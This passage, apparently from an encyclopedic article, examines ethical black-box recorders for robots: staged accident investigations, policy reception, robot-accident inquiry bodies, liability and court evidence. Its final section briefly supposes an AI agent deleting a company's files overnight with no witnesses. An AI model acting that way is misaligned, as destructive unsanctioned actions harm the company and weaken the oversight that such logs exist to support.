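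The investigators could not go on to ask why the power had failed, because an organiser had disconnected it. With a real exoskeleton, they would have had to examine the battery, the wiring and the maintenance records. Their conclusion was correct for the fictional accident but not for its staging, because the volunteer was not actually lifting anything when the power went off. An expert might have noticed this from the elbow torques recorded just before the readings fell to zero.

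The investigators also counted Paul's own decisions among the causes. Ignoring the advice to rest passes the counterfactual test from why-because analysis, since he would otherwise not have been holding a box when the power failed. Working without a supervisor is a more doubtful cause, because a supervisor could not have kept the power on, though one might have stopped him from lifting or fetched help sooner. Winfield and colleagues don't mention the investigators drawing a why-because graph, so the published trial covers the interviews and the recorder but not the team's chosen method of causal analysis.

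The investigators made four recommendations:

| Recommendation | What it responds to |
| --- | --- |
| Co-workers must always keep a minimum safe distance from the wearer | The scuffle |
| A senior manager's instruction to stop work or wait for a supervisor should be mandatory | Paul's return to work |
| A fail-safe should prevent the exoskeleton from freezing under load when the power fails | The power loss |
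| An alarm should warn the wearer if the muscle sensors fail | The unplanned gap in the data |

Much as aviation's rules require, the last one, which is not in the Oxford manuscript, addresses a hazard the investigators found by chance. It may be aimed at the wrong problem, because Winfield and colleagues say only that the recorder did not capture the sensors' data. The sensors themselves may have been working.

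### What the investigators said afterwards

The zeros in the log raise a similar doubt. Winfield and colleagues call them unambiguous evidence of a power loss, but later in the same paper they report that a record full of zeros could mean that either the robot or the recorder had failed. The investigators' high confidence must therefore have rested partly on the accounts of Paul and the paramedic, who both said the exoskeleton would not move.

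The debriefing produced a remedy, a regular "heartbeat" record showing that the robot is powered up and working. The heartbeat would help most if the recorder had its own power supply and a separate way to check its connection, because on this exoskeleton a dropped Bluetooth link would have stopped the heartbeat just as a power cut would.

Macrae and Hughes also found the data hard to interpret. They wanted an exoskeleton expert on the team to question the manufacturer in detail, and they suggested a tool to plot the values over time or replay them as an animation. So somebody on the team needs to know about robots, though the lead investigator may not. The five-person team that Winfield and colleagues proposed in 2021 would have included such a person.

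In retrospect, the two investigators thought they should have read the log before interviewing anyone, because they could have asked more pointed questions. But they also saw a risk in reading it first, since data can be persuasive even when incomplete. An investigator who has already seen the zeros in the log may stop listening when the manager describes how upset Paul was. Investigators could avoid the choice by interviewing the main witnesses both before and after reading the log, and a real investigation lasting weeks would have time for this.

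The project's investigators noticed from the witnesses that people describe social robots as they would a person or an animal, for instance as "shy" (Salvini, Pattinson and colleagues, 2024, *On Robots with Reasoning Capabilities and Human-like Appearance and Behaviour*). But it would be surprising to hear a flight crew call the flight control system "a bit aggressive".

Such testimony is hard to compare with a log, because a "shy" robot may have kept its distance, turned away or been slow to answer, and each of these would leave different data. An investigator can ask the witness what the robot physically did, but Salvini and colleagues give a reason to keep the original word too: people use the intentions they see in a robot to predict what it will do, and act accordingly. Someone who believes that a robot doesn't want them to come near may leave it alone when they should have switched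 it off, and their mistaken belief is then one of the causes of the accident.

### Whether the recorder made the difference

The team reports success in every investigation except the unresolved scuffle. That is encouraging, but the team ran only three scenarios, none more than twice. It also didn't test investigators without a recorder, so it is unclear how often they would have reached the same conclusions from the witnesses alone. Winfield and colleagues nevertheless list the recorder's "critical role" as one of the two main findings of the exoskeleton study. The power loss supports this finding, since the log helped to decide between two plausible accounts. The team hasn't published how investigators reached their answers in the care-robot and robot-dog cases, so those cases can't yet support it.

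The organisers also planned the main failures, knowing what their recorder could capture. A complete power cut leaves an obvious trace. The loss of the muscle data was the only unplanned technical fault, so it was perhaps the most realistic part of the exercise. It left the investigators unsure about the scuffle.

Some of the investigators were close to the project. Macrae co-wrote the 2021 framework and took part in the robot-dog case before leading the exoskeleton investigation. Macrae also co-wrote the 2020 plan, which would have kept project researchers off the investigation team. Winfield calls Macrae a leading authority on accident investigation, and nobody had told Macrae the exoskeleton story in advance. But Macrae helped to design the procedure, so Macrae's success with it is weak evidence that a safety inspector with no connection to the team could follow it.

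Winfield and colleagues acknowledge that their staged accidents lack the strict repeatability expected of scientific experiments, but reply that the same is true of any experiment with real robots and real people. This is fair for a single performance, but other experimenters compensate by recruiting many participants and comparing groups. The team could do something similar without staging more accidents, by filming the interviews once and showing them to a dozen pairs of investigators, only half of whom would also get the log. The investigators couldn't ask their own questions, but the team would find out how much the log helps.

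## Reception, adoption and objections

The press liked the proposal. The Guardian covered the 2017 paper within weeks, and Futurism's *Experts Want Robots to Have an "Ethical Black Box"* repeated Winfield's warning to the Guardian that without a log it would be "more or less impossible to tell what happened". Futurism raised no objections and quoted Missy Cummings, a drone specialist at Duke University, on the lack of accepted ways to oversee AI. Her remark was not an endorsement of the recorder, because she made it to the BBC in March, before Winfield and Jirotka presented their paper in July.

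Much of the later publicity came from people connected with the project. Grieman (2022) made the case in *We need to investigate when robots cause accidents*, published on the World Economic Forum's website in March, shortly before serving as an investigator in the care-robot pilot. The team also presented its draft standard to robotics experts and policy makers at a roundtable with a cross-party group of British parliamentarians interested in data. Such groups can draw attention to an idea but cannot make law. According to the Responsible Technology Institute's *The open standard on the ethical black box for robots*, one member of the House of Lords chaired the roundtable and another spoke, alongside Jirotka and Winfield.

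The engineers' association IEEE publishes a standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, IEEE 7001-2021, which sets levels of transparency for five groups of people, including accident investigators. The standard brought the idea into the profession, but Winfield is its first-named author, so it isn't a sign that people outside the project had been persuaded.

Evidence that the proposal has influenced policy is limited. In February 2025, about 650 invited people attended the first conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI in Paris. It ended with a ten-item call to action, and the fifth item included "mandatory reporting of incidents". Winfield wrote afterwards, "This is something I lobbied for." Others may have lobbied for it too, and the call to action is not binding.

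Manufacturers have been slower to adopt the proposal. In 2021 Winfield and colleagues planned to publish two open-source model recorders, one in hardware and one in software, for industrial partners to try out. They hoped that industry would eventually agree on separate standards for self-driving cars, healthcare robots and toys. Tribonix came closest to taking part, by lending its exoskeleton and helping to plan the staged accident. The team has not reported any manufacturer fitting a recorder to every machine it sells.

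### Who would investigate

The 2021 chapter ends by asking whom to call after a robot accident, "after the paramedics, that is". Britain had an Air Accidents Investigation Branch but no equivalent for social robots. Winfield and colleagues went through the bodies that might step in:

| Accident | Possible investigator | Expected difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-driving car in Britain | Police road-accident unit | It would struggle to explain a failure of the car's AI |
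| Self-driving car in the US | National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) | Few; it had already investigated five such accidents |
| Robot in a care home | Care Quality Commission or Health and Safety Executive | Both probably lacked the expertise |
| Robot in another workplace or a school | Health and Safety Executive | It probably lacked the expertise |
| Surgical or healthcare robot | Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch | It would need a new robot branch |
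| Robot anywhere else | The manufacturer | Nobody could make it investigate |

They concluded that these British regulators would have to set up robot branches as social robots spread. They considered it even more urgent to start recording every accident and near miss. Until then, they wanted every robot to carry a label showing its make, model and manufacturer's contact details.

Parliament has since passed the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, which provides for statutory inspectors whose main purpose is to identify, understand and reduce the risks of harm from authorised automated vehicles on roads in Great Britain. It is "no part of that purpose to establish blame or liability". Section 63 lets an inspector require people to hand over information, items or material, and order them not to "access, disturb, move or alter" anything the inspector specifies.

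Such powers would have helped in Rose's case, because an inspector could have demanded the robot's log and told the neighbours not to reset the robot.

The inspectors have yet to start work. Ministers were still seeking advice on the scheme in December 2025, when the UK Government published *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, a call for evidence with a chapter on incident investigation. One question was what skills the inspectors should have, according to *Beyond the green light*, by the law firm Shoosmiths. The planned framework still included the independent investigation function in June 2026, when ministers published another consultation, the UK Government's *Automated Vehicles*. In *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, the law firm CMS expects the Act to be fully in force in the second half of 2027.

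The new function looks very much like what Winfield and Jirotka asked for, but their proposal may not have influenced it. Shoosmiths describes the function as modelled on Britain's air, rail and marine accident branches, which are much older than RoboTIPS, and two groups that copied the same institutions would arrive at similar designs independently.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has rules on logging and on reporting serious incidents. The logs and reports could give an investigator evidence, but the rules don't create an investigation body like those for air accidents. A company has less reason to be frank with the authority that enforces the law against it than with an investigator who cannot punish it.

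### A crash in Santa Monica

A crash in Santa Monica, California, in January 2026 shows how investigation works where the institutions exist. A driverless Waymo car, which counts as a social robot in the team's broad sense, hit a 9-year-old girl near an elementary school. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), she got out of a car in a queue and ran across the road between that car and the one in front. The Waymo, which had just dropped off a passenger and was travelling at 17 mph, braked but struck her near its front right headlight. She reported minor injuries. A Waymo employee in Michigan called the emergency services, and the car stayed nearby until the police came.

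Two federal inquiries followed. The NTSB is looking for the probable cause and intends to recommend ways to prevent similar crashes. It has made Waymo and the local police parties to its investigation. Five days after the crash, the regulator, NHTSA, opened a preliminary evaluation of a possible defect. Waymo had told NHTSA about the collision on the day of the crash, and it filed the compulsory report on the day the evaluation opened.

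The NTSB's investigators had video from both the car and a school security camera, so they could check the company's evidence against the school's. The crash happened in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15 mph one. NHTSA (2026) mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. An investigator who follows the Swiss cheese model would want to know whether the car should have slowed down sooner, but also why the lower limit ended where it did and how the school managed its morning traffic, which the car's recordings would not show.

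Within a week, the girl's accident had led to a compulsory report and the involvement of an independent safety investigator and a regulator, although the NTSB had not determined a probable cause as of 3 March 2026. If a household robot had knocked her over in a kitchen with the same force, her family might have had only the phone number on its label to call.

### Learning and liability

The team has never quite chosen between the accountability promised in the 2017 paper and the no-blame rule. Winfield again promised accountability and responsibility when he introduced the draft standard in 2022. The Responsible Technology Institute describes the recorder, in a single sentence, as a way of both "ensuring accountability" and letting manufacturers learn from errors.

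The usual answer is to keep the safety investigation separate from any inquiry into legal liability. *Human Psychology and Robot Evidence in the Courtroom* (2024), a chapter on American procedure, explains how the National Transportation Safety Board does this. The board cannot impose penalties, and courts cannot admit its finding of probable cause as evidence, so companies have more reason to disclose what they know. But the chapter also points out that the board's process does not compensate victims and is unsuited to criminal justice. An injured person still needs a court to obtain compensation, and the court will want the robot's log as evidence.

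One option is to protect witness interviews and the investigators' analysis but give courts the raw data. The no-blame rule exists to make people candid, and candour does not affect what a recorder logs. But manufacturers decide what the recorder is set to log, and one that expects the data to be used in court has a reason to record little. The draft standard would allow this because many of its fields are optional. A fixed list of compulsory data would largely prevent it.

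Fear of liability can also distort the data a company records. Salvini and colleagues quote an example from legal scholars who study AI evidence. A car maker might set its drowsiness detector to sound at the first sign of a tired driver, to reduce its potential liability. After a crash, the log would show an alarm, and a court might conclude that the driver had ignored a serious warning.

Criminal investigators may also need the same data. In October 2026 German police seized a humanoid robot that had allegedly groped a teenage girl (CBS News, *Robot allegedly used to grope teen girl seized by German police*, 2026). They wanted to know whether somebody had deliberately controlled its actions. A recorder that logged the user's commands separately from the robot's own decisions could help answer that. Keeping such a log from the police because its designers meant it for safety research would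 be perverse.

### Control of the data

Today an investigator would often depend on the manufacturer for the log and for help reading it. Salvini and colleagues recall two cases in which companies refused to help the police. Apple would not unlock the iPhone of one of the attackers in the 2015 San Bernardino shooting, and the FBI needed a third party's help to get in. In 2017 Amazon resisted handing over data from a murder suspect's Echo speaker, citing the constitutional right to free speech.

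These companies were protecting their customers' privacy and weren't on trial themselves. A robot's manufacturer may be a party to the lawsuit, with more to lose from disclosure. Salvini and colleagues therefore want investigators to always be able to extract the raw data from the recorder. An open format would help, provided it also required manufacturers to explain their decision codes.

Legal powers are the other remedy. British inspectors will be able to demand information, and the NTSB can issue subpoenas that federal courts enforce. According to *Human Psychology and Robot Evidence in the Courtroom*, critics still worry that the companies taking part in an NTSB investigation are often its only source of information. Investigators can subpoena only documents they know to ask for and data that the robot stored, and they must still work out which of the many variables matter.

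Stronger powers over household data also raise privacy concerns. Salvini and colleagues ask whether a robot that can recognise a crime or dangerous behaviour should alert the authorities, as people might expect a human witness to do. They wonder whether this would make people feel safer or just add to surveillance. For example, someone who accepts a robot because it will call an ambulance may not want it to report their drinking.

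### Homes and airlines

Air-accident investigators can rely on safeguards that a home lacks, including licensed pilots, maintenance records and airline safety departments that look into near misses. If Rose's robot nearly trips her, she will probably tell nobody, and a chance to prevent a later accident will be lost.

A national agency could not fill this gap by itself. *Human Psychology and Robot Evidence in the Courtroom* reports that the NTSB has about 400 employees and an annual budget of roughly $110 million to cover every mode of transport in the United States. It already has to choose which accidents to investigate. If household robots become as common as vacuum cleaners, an agency of that size could investigate only a tiny fraction of their accidents.

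Healthcare may be a better precedent than aviation. Hospitals are crowded, their patients are frail and things often go wrong, yet staff in the English National Health Service report more than 2 million safety incidents a year, according to figures that Winfield and colleagues cite. About 50,000 of these cause moderate to severe harm or death. Large-scale reporting is therefore possible without aviation's controlled conditions. But it needs people whose job includes reporting, so a care home is a more promising place to start reporting robot accidents than a private flat.

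For robots in private homes, manufacturers would have to do much of the work that airlines do for themselves. They could collect records of near misses automatically, since a robot can log a sudden stop without its owner filling in a form. The team hopes responsible companies would investigate accidents, bring in outside experts and share the results. Regulators require airlines to do much of this, but a toy maker has little reason to publicise its near misses unless the law requires its competitors to do the same.

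### A robot's word in court

Some accidents will have no human witness. Salvini and colleagues discuss the "Molly problem", in which an empty self-driving car hits a girl who is crossing the road alone. In a survey about this case, 73% of respondents expected a ban on driving software that could not recall what had happened, 12% did not, and the rest were unsure. People evidently want an account from the machine, but courts may not be good at judging one.

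A robot cannot testify in court, because it is not a legal person. But Salvini and colleagues think a court might accept a robot's explanation, given in ordinary language, as another way of presenting its stored data. They fear that a judge who knows little about AI would accept the explanation without question, since a machine can seem more reliable than people, who lie and misremember. They add that the common law in Britain presumes a computer was working properly when it produced its data, and that rebutting this requires an expert, whom a poor defendant may not be able to afford.

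How a robot presents itself may also affect the verdict. *Human Psychology and Robot Evidence in the Courtroom* describes an experiment in which people riding in a simulated self-driving car had a crash that another driver had clearly caused. Some people's car had a name, a gender and a human voice, while the others' drove identically but had none of these. The first group trusted their car more after the crash and blamed it significantly less. In another study, people judged hypothetical crashes in which a human driver and an automated system had both made mistakes, and they blamed the machine less.

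If jurors behave the same way, a manufacturer could improve its chances in court by giving its robot a pleasant voice, and more of the blame would fall on the people around the robot. Winfield and colleagues mention a related idea, the "moral crumple zone", in which human operators take the blame for failures they could not fully control. In the Rose case, a court might blame the cleaner who used the disinfectant wipes.

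Robot recordings also have advantages over human testimony. Human memories change each time people recall them, and jurors tend to mistake a confident witness for an accurate one. Leading questions can't alter a recording. But *Human Psychology and Robot Evidence in the Courtroom* goes too far in calling what robots record "verifiable and provable without additional corroboration". The investigators of the exoskeleton accident needed Paul and the paramedic to help confirm what the zeros in the exoskeleton's log meant.

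The chapter suggests that expert decision-makers, such as the NTSB's investigators, would be less easily swayed by a robot's explanation. That is plausible, but the chapter also reports that experienced forecasters relied on an algorithm's advice less than lay people did and were less accurate as a result, so experts can also trust too little. Salvini and colleagues advise investigators to treat the robot's explanation as one piece of evidence among several and never to rest a case on it alone. A court could adopt the same rule and insist on seeing the raw log whenever someone offers the robot's explanation as evidence.

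### AI systems without a body

The 2017 paper proposed recorders for "robots and autonomous systems", a phrase broad enough to include software that controls no machinery. Developers of AI agents have since proposed recorders and incident reports, including the tamper-evident logs and redacted reports described earlier. One of them calls its system a flight recorder. The name alone doesn't show that the developer drew on Winfield and Jirotka's work, because aviation's black box is widely known.

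Investigators can easily apply parts of the method to an agent. They can ask what it received, what it decided and what it did. They can still apply the counterfactual test, sometimes by rerunning the agent's model as they might rerun a robot's.

But they would have less to check the log against. Rose's investigators had an overturned chair, a neighbour, a paramedic and a cleaner. If an agent deletes a company's files overnight, there may be no witnesses, and the agent's log may be most of the evidence, so it matters more that someone other than the developer can vouch for it.

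The aviation analogy also fits some agents better than household robots. A bank that runs thousands of agents has engineers, managers and maintenance records, and could set up a safety department to investigate near misses, as an airline does. Someone who uses an agent at home to book a holiday is in much the same position as Rose.
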